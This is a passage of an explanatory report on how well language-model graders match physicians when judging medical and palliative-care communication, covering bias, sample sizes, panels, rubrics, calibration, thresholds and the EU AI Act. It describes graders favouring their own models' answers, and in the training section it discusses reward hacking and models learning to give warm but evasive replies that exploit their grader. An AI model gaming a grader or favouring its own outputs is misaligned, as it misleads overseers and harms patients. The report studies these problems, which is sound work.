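Human raters sometimes say they cannot judge a reply. *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models do the same. The researchers built MedQADE, a set of 3,800 German medical examination questions, each a sentence with one gap to fill. Five models answered every question, giving 19,000 answers. Physicians and nine graders marked each answer correct or incorrect, or declined to judge it.

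All ten physicians marked the answers to 200 questions. The researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.709 (95% interval 0.668 to 0.746). The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the majority of all ten physicians (0.619 to 0.754). The other graders' kappas ranged from 0.327 to 0.616. Philipp and colleagues caution that overlapping intervals do not prove that Gemini was as good as a physician.

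Most graders favoured their own answers and those of related models. Five of the graders had also written answers, and four of these marked their own answers correct more often than graders from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct 4 points less often. In five of six comparisons, graders also favoured a related model's answers, by 4 to 12 points. The researchers measured this bias by comparing graders with one another, not with the physicians. As with the doctors' questions described earlier, part of the bias may come from shared beliefs about the right answer.

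The physicians declined to judge more often when they found the question hard. The graders mostly did not:

| Who judged | Declined on the easiest questions | Declined on the hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.5% |

The two graders that agreed most closely with the physicians never declined to give a verdict in 19,000 answers. Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 12% of the answers that all ten had marked. It gave a firm verdict on every one, so a supervisor who planned to review only the cases it flagged as uncertain would have had none to review.

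The comparison is not entirely fair to the models. Physicians and models alike were instructed to decline only if they lacked the medical expertise to judge an answer. A neurologist has an obvious reason to decline a question about skin disease, while a general model may not. The physicians also varied widely, with the middle half declining between 7% and 41% of the time on the hardest questions. The agreement figures left out answers that a rater declined, so the physicians could skip some difficult cases that Gemini had to mark.

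Gemma 3 4B declined more than any other grader and also agreed least with the physicians. Declining helps only if a grader does it mainly on answers it would otherwise misgrade, and Philipp and colleagues did not test whether this was the case.

In palliative care, a grader would often have good reason to decline to grade a reply. For example, a transcript without timings does not show whether "I'm very sorry" came before a long, shared silence or a quick change of subject. An instruction to decline only for lack of expertise would not cover this case, so the designer would need to add a label for missing evidence and check that the grader uses it.

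### Rare errors and small samples

A grader can miss every case of a rare fault and still have high overall agreement and kappa, because rare cases have little effect on either measure. Suppose experts fail 300 of 1,000 replies, 20 of them for avoidance, and the grader passes those 20 but matches the experts on the rest. Its agreement is 98% and its kappa is 0.95.

Even a false approval rate can hide the problem if it combines several kinds of error. By physician A's labels, the doctor responded inadequately in 48 of the 95 SycoEval-EM conversations, and the panel approved 6 of those 48 (12.5%). It approved at most 2 of the 43 in which the doctor gave in to the request, but at least 4 of the 5 in which the doctor avoided it.

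In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted faults in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. An existing benchmark's grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A separate check of each step in unaltered runs that the grader had accepted found nine in which the agent had correctly ordered nothing but had never looked up the result that justified that decision.

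Researchers therefore need to count each kind of error separately, with enough examples of each. The table shows the 95% interval for a grader's true miss rate, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard one for small samples:

| Examples of the error | None missed | One missed | All missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–43% | 4–62% | 57–100% |
| 10 | 0–28% | 2–40% | 72–100% |
| 20 | 0–16% | 1–24% | 84–100% |
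| 50 | 0–7% | 0.4–10% | 93–100% |
| 100 | 0–4% | 0.2–5% | 96–100% |

Five or ten examples can reveal that a grader often misses a type of reply, but they can't rule it out. The SycoEval-EM panel labelled none of physician A's five cases or physician B's ten as avoidance, so its true miss rate is probably at least 57% by A's standard and 72% by B's. Even if it had caught all five of A's cases, it could still miss two in five such cases in general. MATRIX had only 20 hazardous dialogues for each kind of patient behaviour, so a grader that caught all 20 of one kind could still miss 16% of such hazards.

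To show that a grader misses fewer than 5% of avoidant replies, researchers would need to test it on at least 73 such replies and find no misses. If avoidance were as common as physician A found, they would have to label about 1,400 conversations to collect that many, nearly all of SycoEval-EM.

Planting errors takes little effort and provides enough examples, but planted errors may be too easy to catch. Another way is to collect replies from situations where errors are likely. Afrasyab (2026) did this in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, while testing GPT-5.4-nano as a grader of overconfident medical answers. The first sets of answers that physicians reviewed contained too few unsafe ones to estimate how many the grader missed. Afrasyab then chose 72 answers to questions with missing information, many from models instructed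 to commit to an answer. Choosing them without looking at the grader's labels kept the estimate fair.

Even then, the physicians' majority found only 6 unsafe answers among the 66 they could judge. The grader caught all six, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be from 61% to 100%. Its main fault was wrongly flagging 45% of the safe answers, a figure that is more certain because there were more safe answers. A second grader, Claude Sonnet 5, had scored 44 of the answers and flagged almost none of the safe ones. But only one of the 44 was unsafe, so the study could not show whether Sonnet 5 was accurate or just lenient.

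Current models may grade too leniently. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models judged whether 50 medical answers expressed uncertainty appropriately. Compared with the stricter of two clinicians, GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 answers and too strict on 1, Claude Opus on 16 and 3, Gemini on 12 and 3, and Grok on 10 and 4.

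## Panels of models, finer rubrics and calibration

A developer whose grader passes too many poor replies can split the rubric into smaller questions, have several models grade each reply, or correct the scores using examples graded by people. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on text that has little to do with end-of-life care. Each helped in some tests but made no difference or worsened the grades in others.

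### Smaller questions

A criterion such as "responds well to emotion" leaves the grader to decide what a good response is. With a finer rubric, the grader might check whether the clinician acknowledged the patient's fear and whether they invited the patient to say more.

For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), clinicians wrote separate criteria for each health conversation, which might require a reply to name a medicine and its dose, and a model marks each criterion as met or unmet. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, report that HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, matched human experts on all 34 criteria OpenAI tested. In their own study, which used eleven broader criteria scored from 1 to 5, the best grader matched clinicians on only four. They suspect that the rubrics explain part of this gap, but the two studies also used different models, questions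 and raters.

*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison because the same grader used both kinds of rubric. Language models explained a hospital discharge to simulated patients, and Google's Gemma 4 graded the conversations. On 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the conversation covered a drug's dose, the grader's kappa with physicians was 0.60, compared with 0.69 between physicians. When it scored naturalness, responsiveness, clarity and clinical relevance from 1 to 5, its average rank correlation with physicians was 0.28, compared with 0.21 between physicians.

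The yes-or-no format may not be the only reason for the checklist's higher agreement. The checklist records what the conversation covered, while the 1-to-5 scores mostly measure how well the educator spoke, which is harder to judge in any format. The checklist also included an item on whether the educator discussed procedures performed in hospital. This counted against educators whose patients had received only medicines, even if they explained those medicines well, and good agreement between raters would not reveal the flaw.

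Clear categories can work well too. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a grader that sorted AI replies to patients' questions about surgery into the same four categories physicians used. The grader agreed with the physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND found that splitting a rubric often made grading worse. They compared a rubric that asks for one overall score with two ways of splitting it. For student essays and AI replies to harmful requests, a model broke the rubric into sub-criteria, and the researchers tuned their weights on examples that another model had written. For biology answers and logs of AI agents ordering DNA, the grader marked the experts' criteria one at a time, giving each a 0 or 1. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the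 scale.

| What the model graded | GPT-4.1: single rubric, split rubric | GPT-4o mini: single rubric, split rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 13.4, 13.6 | 12.9, 16.7 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8, 23.5 | 14.6, 25.1 |
| Biology answers | 12.0, 14.4 | 17.5, 14.8 |
| DNA-ordering logs | 3.8, 8.6 | 10.5, 13.1 |

Splitting worsened results most on harmful requests, perhaps because whether a reply helps someone do harm is already close to a single question. On the biology answers, it seemed to help the smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, possibly because small models struggle to apply many criteria at once.

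HealthBench's clinicians wrote the small criteria themselves, so each criterion had a human answer to match. For the essays and harmful requests, however, people had given only overall judgements, and a model had to guess which parts made up those judgements. A palliative care team would therefore do better to have its experts write and score the small questions than to have a model derive them from an overall mark. RAND's tests are also weak evidence about how a current model would handle such questions, because they used older models and no medical conversations.

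Adding explanation to a rubric also has mixed effects. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open models on German hospital documents. When they added detailed rules for each criterion, all six models' scores moved further from the experts' on scored criteria such as thoroughness. The researchers suggest that the rules replaced a reasonable understanding of "thorough" with an unfamiliar definition. Expert-scored examples brought most of the models closer to the experts. But when the models checked letters to patients for errors on a pass-or-fail basis, similarly detailed rules helped four of the six catch more.

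A reply can meet every item on a well-written checklist and still be poor communication. Suppose a rubric gives one point each for naming the patient's emotion, asking an open question and avoiding jargon. An oncologist who says, "You sound frightened. What worries you most? Anyway, let's book the scan," earns all three points without waiting for the patient to answer.

One safeguard is to let a serious fault limit the other marks. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tested AI second opinions on difficult cases. They gave 0 for factual accuracy to any final report that contained an important invented fact. If the report based its diagnosis or treatment plan on that fact, those criteria could score no more than 1 out of 3. A palliative care rubric could similarly cap a clinician's other marks for changing the subject after a patient asks about dying.

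### Why panels often help little

A panel, or jury, combines the scores of several models. Its low cost makes it tempting. Williams and colleagues paid clinicians about $9 per response, while their most expensive automated grader cost about 12 cents.

Researchers tested five models as graders of answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight of the eleven criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on eight. A panel that averaged all five models' scores with equal weight matched the clinicians on only one criterion. The best weighted panel matched them on five, one more than Claude Opus 4.1 alone. Even this small gain may be overstated, because the researchers chose the weights to fit the same clinicians' scores that they then used to test the panel.

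A grader counted as a "match" on a criterion if its expected score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians', even if it gave different marks to the same responses. On individual responses, the average kappa was 0.22 between a model and a clinician, compared with 0.32 between clinicians and 0.53 between models.

The high agreement between models helps explain why panels fell short of expectations. Nearly every model gave every response a perfect score on potential for demographic bias, although the local clinicians did not. Changing the models' weights cannot correct this, because any weighted average of five perfect scores is also perfect.

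A formula shows how much a panel can gain. Let r be the average grader's correlation with the experts, k the number of graders, and s their average correlation with each other. If the graders spread their scores about equally widely, then:

Panel's correlation with experts = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × s))

Jang and colleagues compared three graders on the quality scores in DischargeBench. The correlation with physicians was 0.276 for Gemma 4, 0.282 for DeepSeek-V4-flash and 0.291 for GPT-5.4. The researchers decided against a panel because the two extra models did not improve agreement. But similar correlations would not rule out a useful panel, since three weak graders can be much better together if they make different mistakes. The table applies the formula to the graders' average correlation of 0.283.

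| Graders' correlation with each other | Panel of three | Panel of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Jang and colleagues report no correlation for the panel or between its members. If the three models were as similar to each other as graders are in other studies, combining them would have added little, and adding seven more similar models would have added almost nothing. Pakull and colleagues found no measurable gain from combining their models. PALLM's method of polling one model several times has the same limit.

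### A study that supports a panel

The best evidence for panels comes from *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), which used 300 cases from South African public hospitals. For each case, two specialists agreed on a diagnosis and then scored one made by an AI model. In 30 cases, they also scored the ward doctors' diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored the same diagnoses, with the specialists' own diagnosis as a reference, and the researchers averaged the three models' scores.

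On patient safety, the three models' correlations with the specialists averaged 0.48 and the panel's was 0.52, about the small gain the formula predicts for models this similar. A second group of specialists re-scored 30 of the diagnoses, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with the first group's, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about −0.1 to 0.6.

Rouillard and colleagues also counted severe errors, in which the specialists considered a diagnosis dangerous but a grader scored its safety at least three points higher on the five-point scale. The published rates are consistent with 95 dangerous diagnoses, on which o3 made 3 severe errors, Claude 5, Gemini 7 and the panel 4, so the panel did no better than o3, its best member. The second group of specialists seems to have made 2 severe errors on 12 dangerous diagnoses, which is a higher rate but comes from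 a very small sample.

The models often failed on the same cases. On five of the diagnoses, at least two models made a severe error. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once on average. The researchers' notes suggest some reasons. In one case, the specialists knew that a stroke patient was young, but the models did not have this information. In another, the specialists mistakenly thought the AI had left out a tuberculosis diagnosis.

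Graders of palliative conversations could make the same errors for similar reasons. Three models that read a transcript without timings all miss a 22-second silence, so adding timings is more useful than adding another model.

The rule for combining scores matters too. The counts imply that all three models made a severe error on only two of the 95 diagnoses, so taking the lowest score instead of the average would have halved the panel's severe errors, but it would also have made an already harsh panel harsher. When only one grader notices a problem, as happened with avoidance in SycoEval-EM, a majority vote discards that grader's finding.

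### High agreement with poor ranking

Another DischargeBench result looks contradictory. For conversation quality, the grader's agreement with physicians was 0.82 on Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, but its rank correlation with them was only 0.28.

Both figures can be right because the physicians and the grader rated most conversations 4 or 5. One physician gave clarity a 5 in 42 of 45 conversations, while the other tended to score about a point lower. On clarity and clinical relevance, the physicians' scores were within one point 85% to 90% of the time but were almost uncorrelated.

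The version of AC2 that Jang and colleagues used gives almost full credit for a one-point difference. On a five-point scale, the credit is 1 − (difference / 4)², so a 4 against a 5 earns 0.94. Suppose two raters ignored the conversations and each tossed a coin to choose between 4 and 5 for every score. They would match half the time and differ by one point otherwise, for an average credit of 0.97. After the correction for chance, their AC2 would be about 0.94, even though their rank correlation would be zero.

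A palliative care team can therefore learn very little from an AC2 of 0.82 about whether the grader can pick out the weakest conversations. The study also doesn't establish how well people could do so, because only 20 conversations had ratings from both physicians, and the 95% interval for their average correlation runs from −0.09 to 0.49. The team would learn more from a test set that included many conversations the experts had scored 1, 2 or 3.

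### Correcting the scores

Calibration uses human-scored examples to convert a grader's scores into the ones experts would probably give. If experts give an average of 3.1 to the replies a grader marks 2, calibration changes every 2 to 3.1. Rouillard and colleagues used a form of calibration called isotonic regression, which never reverses the order of the grader's scores. If the experts' average is lower for the higher of two neighbouring marks, it gives both marks the same value.

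Before the correction, the panel scored diagnoses 0.9 to 1.3 points lower than the specialists did, depending on the criterion. Afterwards, the average difference was zero. To check this, the researchers repeatedly fitted the correction on four-fifths of the diagnoses and tested it on the rest.

The correction did not and cannot improve the ranking, because replies that got the same mark before still get the same mark after. On safety, the correction reduced the panel's typical error (the root mean square) from about 1.7 points to 1.3. From the published correlation, I estimate that giving every diagnosis the same average safety score would produce an error of about 1.5, so the corrected scores are only modestly better for any single case.

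Calibration can also make a harsh grader less safe. The severe-error counts above come from the uncorrected scores, and the correction raised the average safety score by 0.9 points. A team that corrects a grader for harshness should recount its false approvals afterwards.

A correction that works for one criterion or kind of text may not work for another. In the German study, the grader that Pakull and colleagues chose for closer analysis scored report summaries 1.31 points too high for succinctness and 0.48 points too low for thoroughness, so no single adjustment could fix both. It also scored usefulness 0.54 points too high on report summaries but 0.21 points too low on nursing summaries. Applying the usefulness correction from the reports to the nursing summaries would increase the error there from 0.21 to 0.75 points.

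### Moving the threshold

If the score is converted to a pass or fail, the team also has to choose a threshold. In this invented example, the grader scores replies out of 100. Adequate replies average 65 and inadequate ones average 45, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12. The last two columns assume 80 adequate and 20 inadequate replies.

| Pass mark | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Inadequate replies passed | Adequate replies failed |
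|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34% | 11% | 7 | 8 |
| 55 | 20% | 20% | 4 | 16 |
| 60 | 11% | 34% | 2 | 27 |
| 65 | 5% | 50% | 1 | 40 |

Raising the pass mark from 50 to 60 stops five poor replies from passing but fails 19 more good ones. Only a grader that better separates good replies from poor ones can reduce both errors at once. The best pass mark depends on how the grades are used. If a person reviews every failed reply, 27 false rejections may be tolerable, but a learner who gets the grades directly would soon stop trusting them.

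The choice of model or prompt can have much the same effect as moving a threshold. Pakull and colleagues tested graders on letters to cancer patients and found that a Qwen model with detailed rules caught 90% of the errors that experts considered major or critical. A version of the model that reasons before answering caught only 62% with the same rules, but more of its warnings were correct. The setting that caught the most errors raised so many false alarms that it had the lowest overall agreement with experts, so a hospital choosing a grader by overall agreement would have rejected it.

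A team also needs to check replies on both sides of the threshold, in realistic proportions. In DischargeBench, physicians confirmed the grader's harmful label on 17 of 35 statements and found harm in 4 of 30 that it had labelled appropriate. Jang and colleagues conclude that the grader raises false alarms about harm more often than it misses harm. But they deliberately oversampled statements with the harmful label, which is rare in ordinary use, since even the worst model's rate of unsafe advice was only about 1%.

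If the grader labeled 10 of 1,000 statements harmful and the other 990 appropriate, then at the rates in the sample, about 5 of the 10 warnings would be false alarms and about 130 of the 990 approved statements would be harmful. The 4-in-30 rate behind the second estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5% to 30%, and it comes only from advice that the patient's notes did not mention. But even at 5%, the grader would miss about 50 harmful statements, ten times the number of false alarms.

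### Validating a grader one criterion at a time

Bokov and colleagues argue that developers should check a grader against physicians separately for each criterion, since good agreement on factual completeness may not extend to safety. A palliative care team could do this in the following steps:

1. Write each criterion as a question that the transcript can answer, such as "Did the clinician acknowledge the patient's fear before giving more information?" Include a "cannot tell" option for questions that depend on tone or silence.
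2. Collect conversations from the kind of clinicians the grader will assess, including beginners. Add enough poor examples for each criterion, and look specifically for rare faults such as evasion.
3. Have at least two palliative care clinicians score every conversation separately before they discuss it. If they can't agree on a criterion, rewrite it or leave it to human judgement.
4. Set aside part of the collection for the final test. Bokov and colleagues tuned their grader's instructions on 80 cases and kept 30 back, with all the ratings for a case on the same side of the split. A team should also keep each clinician's conversations together, so that the test measures performance on new people.
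5. Use the rest to compare a short rubric, scored examples and separate yes-or-no questions. Try a panel as well, but keep it only if it beats the best single model. Then fit any correction and choose a threshold for each criterion.
6. Run the chosen version once on the conversations set aside, and report the false approval and false rejection rates for each criterion with their intervals.
7. Decide separately how to use each criterion. The grader might be good enough to check whether clinicians invite questions, while a person continues to judge emotional support.
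8. Once the grader is in use, have clinicians review a random sample of its passes as well as its fails. Repeat the validation after any change of model, prompt, patient group or language. In the Rwandan study, MedGemma became more lenient and GPT-5 harsher when they graded in Kinyarwanda instead of English.

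## What wrong approvals and wrong rejections do in healthcare

A grader with the same error rates can be useful in one job and harmful in another, because jobs differ in the share of poor replies and in who is harmed by mistakes. The examples below compare three uses of the same hypothetical grader, which has a false approval rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10%.

### Coaching a clinician

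Suppose a clinician practises with a simulated patient and gives 30 replies, 10 of them poor. The grader criticises 8 of the poor replies and praises the other 2. It also criticises 2 of the 20 good ones. So 8 of its 10 criticisms are right, and the clinician learns about faults that nobody else may ever have mentioned.

Wrong praise does more harm here than wrong criticism because it encourages the clinician to repeat a poor reply, and most of that harm falls on patients who were not in the session.

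Wrong criticism mainly wastes the clinician's time and lowers their confidence, but it can also affect patients. A doctor who gets a low grade because the transcript left out a long, shared silence might start talking through silences. Experienced clinicians can ignore a criticism they disagree with, as some of PAL's users presumably did, but a first-year student has less experience to judge it by. Learners of any level are less likely to question praise, so a supervisor who has time to check only a few comments should include some of the favourable ones.

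### Deciding an examination or an appraisal

Suppose the same grader marks 200 students, 20 of whom are inadequate. It passes 4 of those 20 and fails 18 of the 180 adequate students, so more than half of its 34 fails are wrong.

The 18 students who wrongly failed may have to pay for a resit, start work late and explain the result to employers. The 4 who wrongly passed will talk to real patients without the extra teaching they needed. Examiners could re-mark all 34 fails and correct the 18 wrong results, but this would not identify the students who wrongly passed.

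Appeals also miss wrong passes, because students appeal against fails and almost never against passes. A school that judged its grader by appeals would therefore hear only that the grader was too harsh. If the school then made the grader more lenient, it would pass more inadequate students and receive fewer complaints.

A resit corrects a wrong rejection only if the error was random. If the grader randomly fails adequate students 10% of the time, 1 in 100 of them will fail twice. But a grader that consistently marks down a quiet or formal manner will fail the same students every time. A grader that is a few points too strict or too lenient also changes results near the pass mark.

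In a staff appraisal, a wrong score can affect someone's pay or promotion. Clinicians also don't choose their patients, and one who sees more angry or frightened families will be graded on harder conversations. Clinicians who know that every visit counts toward their appraisal may start to recite phrases that earn points on the rubric.

### Approving AI-written replies

Suppose a hospital's model drafts 1,000 replies to patients' messages and 50 of them are inadequate. Drafts that the automated grader approves go straight to patients, and a nurse reads the ones it flags.

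| | Inadequate drafts | Adequate drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader approves | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Grader flags | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Ten poor replies go out. At a minute per draft, the nurse reads for about two and a quarter hours instead of nearly 17. But 95 of the 135 drafts she reads are fine, so about 70% of the flags are false alarms. In the coaching example, only 20% of the criticisms were wrong, because a much larger share of the replies were poor.

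The nurse will probably read flagged drafts faster after finding nothing wrong in dozens of them. In a study mentioned earlier, physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of the errors. If the nurse caught a third of the 40 poor drafts that the grader flagged, about 27 would still reach patients, along with the 10 that the grader approved, making about 37 of the original 50. She should do better if each flag quotes the doubtful sentence, but a hospital can find out only by testing the nurse and the grader together.

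Another risk is that reviewers defer to the software. Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* that clinicians may be especially prone to this in end-of-life care, where the work is emotionally demanding and they may want to offload some of it.

Better drafts make the flags less reliable. If the drafting model improves and only 25 of the 1,000 drafts are inadequate, the grader will correctly flag 20 and wrongly flag about 98, so 83% of its flags will be false alarms. Fewer poor replies will go out, but the nurse will have even less reason to take a flag seriously.

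Spot checks of the approved drafts are necessary but weak. If a clinician reads 50 of the 865 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten poor replies is about 45%. A hospital would have to combine the results of many such checks to tell whether its false approval rate had risen. That rate may also be higher than expected if the hospital measured it on human-written replies, because some graders score AI-written text more generously.

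How much either error harms a patient depends on the message. A man with cancer in his spine writes that his legs have felt weak since yesterday. This can be a sign of pressure on the spinal cord, which needs urgent treatment. If the grader approves a kind reply that suggests mentioning it at his next appointment, he could lose the ability to walk. But if the draft correctly tells him to go to hospital at once and the grader flags it, the advice may wait in the nurse's queue overnight. Urgent messages therefore need to go to a person immediately, whether or not the grader approves the draft.

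### When the grade trains the model

Developers also use graders to train the models that write the replies. In this training, called reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same message, a grader scores them, and the training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model therefore also learns from the grader's mistakes, which can affect its replies to every patient.

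Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, describe such a system from the health technology company Optum. They started with criteria that physicians had written for individual conversations in one part of HealthBench, and condensed them into 29 general ones. For each question, a model selects the relevant criteria and a grader checks every reply against them:

Reward = (good criteria met − bad criteria met) / number of criteria selected

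The training method compares each reply's reward with the group average. To see how a grader's error gets into the model, suppose the grader uses three criteria: answering the patient's question, acknowledging her feelings and offering support. The model writes four replies to "Will I be at the wedding?" Two gently explain that she may not live until June and offer to help her plan for that. The other two are just as warm but never answer the question.

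| Grader | Reward for honest replies | Reward for evasive replies | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.00 | 0.67 | To answer |
| Credits the evasive replies with an answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | Nothing from this message |
| Also denies the honest replies credit for support | 0.67 | 1.00 | To avoid answering |

A false approval is enough to remove the model's incentive to answer. If the grader also finds honesty slightly cold, training actively favours evasion.

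The models that Yang and colleagues trained this way did better than models trained with simpler rubrics when GPT-4.1 graded their replies against physicians' original criteria for each conversation. In the model they examined in detail, accuracy, completeness and instruction-following improved, but communication quality was about the same whichever rubric they used. The communication result is only weak evidence about emotional conversations, because the training covered tasks such as interpreting laboratory results and writing clinical notes.

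Yang and colleagues warn about reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without giving better replies. It might rely on stock phrases, add unnecessary disclaimers or concentrate on criteria that the grader can easily detect. Their models did not write longer replies, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't rule out other shortcuts. A model trained on a palliative care rubric might begin every message with "I can hear how hard this is." In Health-SCORE's training, all selected criteria counted equally. If a palliative care team did the same, leaving out an urgent warning would lower a reply's score by the same amount as leaving out a kind word.

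A more accurate grader doesn't always produce a better model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained two small models on medical and scientific questions, using two graders and several ways of asking for a verdict. When the larger grader scored each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, its verdicts became less accurate in all four settings tested, but the scores produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because scoring from 0 to 10 produces fewer ties, so training has more differences between replies to learn from. Most of the gains were small, such as a rise from 0.158 to 0.164 on HealthBench.

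Checking all the criteria in one request costs less than checking them one at a time, but it led the smaller grader to mark more criteria as met, including more that were not. The larger grader changed much less. Across both graders, checking everything at once led to the worse model in 10 of 16 comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues took the correct verdicts from a vote of three stronger models, without human ratings, and used one of the three to score the trained models' replies. If the grader and the stronger models all rated warm but evasive replies highly, a model could learn to evade and its test score would rise. The study did not examine whether the trained models had learned their grader's mistakes. A palliative care team that trained a model this way would need clinicians to read its replies, because a rising score could mean that the replies had improved or that the model had learned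 to exploit the grader.

Developers can also have the grader pick the best of several drafts without changing the model. In the same study, choosing from 4 drafts raised the average score by 7.8 points and choosing from 40 raised it by 17.2. But a larger set is more likely to contain a poor draft that the grader wrongly approves. In the screening example, 1 draft in 100 was inadequate and wrongly approved. At that rate, a set of 4 has a 4% chance of including at least one such draft, and a set of 40 has a 33% chance. How often the grader would choose such a draft depends on how highly the grader scores it.

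### Bias in palliative care answers

Average error rates can hide unequal treatment of different patients. Akhras and colleagues built the Palliative Care Adversarial Dataset (PCAD) to test for this in models that answer clinicians' questions. It contains 100 questions that invite a biased answer, such as whether Black patients need fewer opioids because they tolerate pain better, and 84 pairs of scenarios that differ only in the patient's ethnicity, age, diagnosis or a combination of these. In July 2024, the researchers gave the questions and scenarios to GPT-4o, and three palliative care physicians in Montreal and London rated the answers.

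On average, the physicians found bias in 33% of the answers to the adversarial questions (95% interval 26% to 40%) and in 26% of the pairs (20% to 32%). Most of the bias was subtle. When a question claimed that pain is natural with age and asked whether to refer patients over 85 with cancer pain, GPT-4o recommended referral but agreed that pain can be a natural part of ageing. It also recommended opioids for both a white and a Hispanic patient who were dying in pain, but it mentioned cultural factors and fear of addiction only for the Hispanic patient.

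The physicians often disagreed. At least one saw bias in 57% of the pairs, but a majority did in only 15%. The adversarial questions were deliberately provocative, so the 33% is not an estimate of how often ordinary questions get biased answers. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Akhras and colleagues point out that human clinicians show well-documented biases in the same areas, so a biased model is not necessarily worse than the people it assists.

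PCAD tested GPT-4o's answers, not its grading. But a model that accepts a false premise when it writes might also accept one when it grades, and so approve the answer about pain and ageing. Researchers could test this by giving a grader the answers that the physicians had already rated. They could also reuse the paired design and change only the patient's age or ethnicity in a transcript. If the clinician's words suit both patients equally well, the grade should stay the same.

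### Rubrics that expect direct disclosure

A rubric can be unfair even if the grader applies it perfectly. Under SOPHIE's form, for example, clinicians are expected to tell the patient the prognosis, but in some families a son or daughter usually hears such news first. This is more common in some cultures, though people within any culture differ.

Suppose an older man with liver cancer tells his doctor, "Talk to my son about that. I don't want the numbers." The doctor checks that he is sure, asks what he does want to discuss, and tells the son the prognosis later. She has respected the patient's clear choice, but the transcript of their conversation contains no prognosis, so a grader following the form would mark her down. If she learned from the grade, she might tell the next patient his prognosis even though he had asked not to hear it.

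A better criterion would be whether the clinician found out how much the patient wanted to know and then acted on the answer. An oncologist who dodges a direct question would still fail, because the question showed that the patient wanted to know. This criterion would also avoid the mistake of guessing a patient's wishes from their ethnicity, as GPT-4o did when it assumed that a Hispanic patient might fear addiction. If the son asks the doctor to hide the diagnosis and the patient has said nothing about it, the doctor would have to ask the patient first to meet the criterion.

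Results from Health-SCORE suggest that irrelevant criteria cause problems in general. Using all 29 criteria every time, instead of only the relevant ones, lowered one model's score on health data tasks from 0.416 to 0.279.

### Accents and transcription errors

Most of the graders described earlier read transcripts, and speech recognition software tends to make more mistakes with accents and dialects that were rare in its training recordings. If an oncologist says, "I can't promise you'll be there in June," and the software writes, "I can promise you'll be there in June," a careful grader will fault her for false reassurance.

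Overall error rates could easily hide the problem. Suppose 100 clinicians communicate well, and 20 of them have an accent that the software handles badly. If the grader wrongly fails 25% of those 20 and 8% of the other 80, the overall false rejection rate is 11.4%, close to the 10% assumed above. Developers therefore need to report errors separately for each group and for each language the grader works in. They should also compare grades based on the software's transcripts with grades based on corrected transcripts, to find out whether the errors come from the transcription or the grader.

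### European rules for grading students and staff

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some that evaluate students or workers. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system for students would be high-risk if its evaluation counts towards a grade or qualification, but not if it only gives feedback to support learning. A system for staff would be high-risk if the employer uses it to monitor or evaluate performance, but not if it gives supportive feedback that only the worker sees and isn't designed to push workers to be more productive.

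The guidelines contain no example about medical communication, but they would probably apply as follows:

| Use of the grader | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A student chooses to practise with it, and it leads to no credential | Not high-risk |
| A course uses it for feedback that does not affect grades | Not high-risk |
| A teacher consults its feedback reports when setting grades | High-risk |
| It marks a final examination | High-risk |
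| A clinician gets private comments on a consultation | Not high-risk |
| Its scores go into the clinician's appraisal | High-risk |

Human sign-off does not take a system out of the high-risk group, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A hospital could also move its system into that group by accident if it screens replies written by staff as well as AI drafts and keeps the scores under each nurse's name, because it may then be evaluating workers.

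These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were running late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for systems that evaluate students and workers will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

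### The ban on inferring emotions

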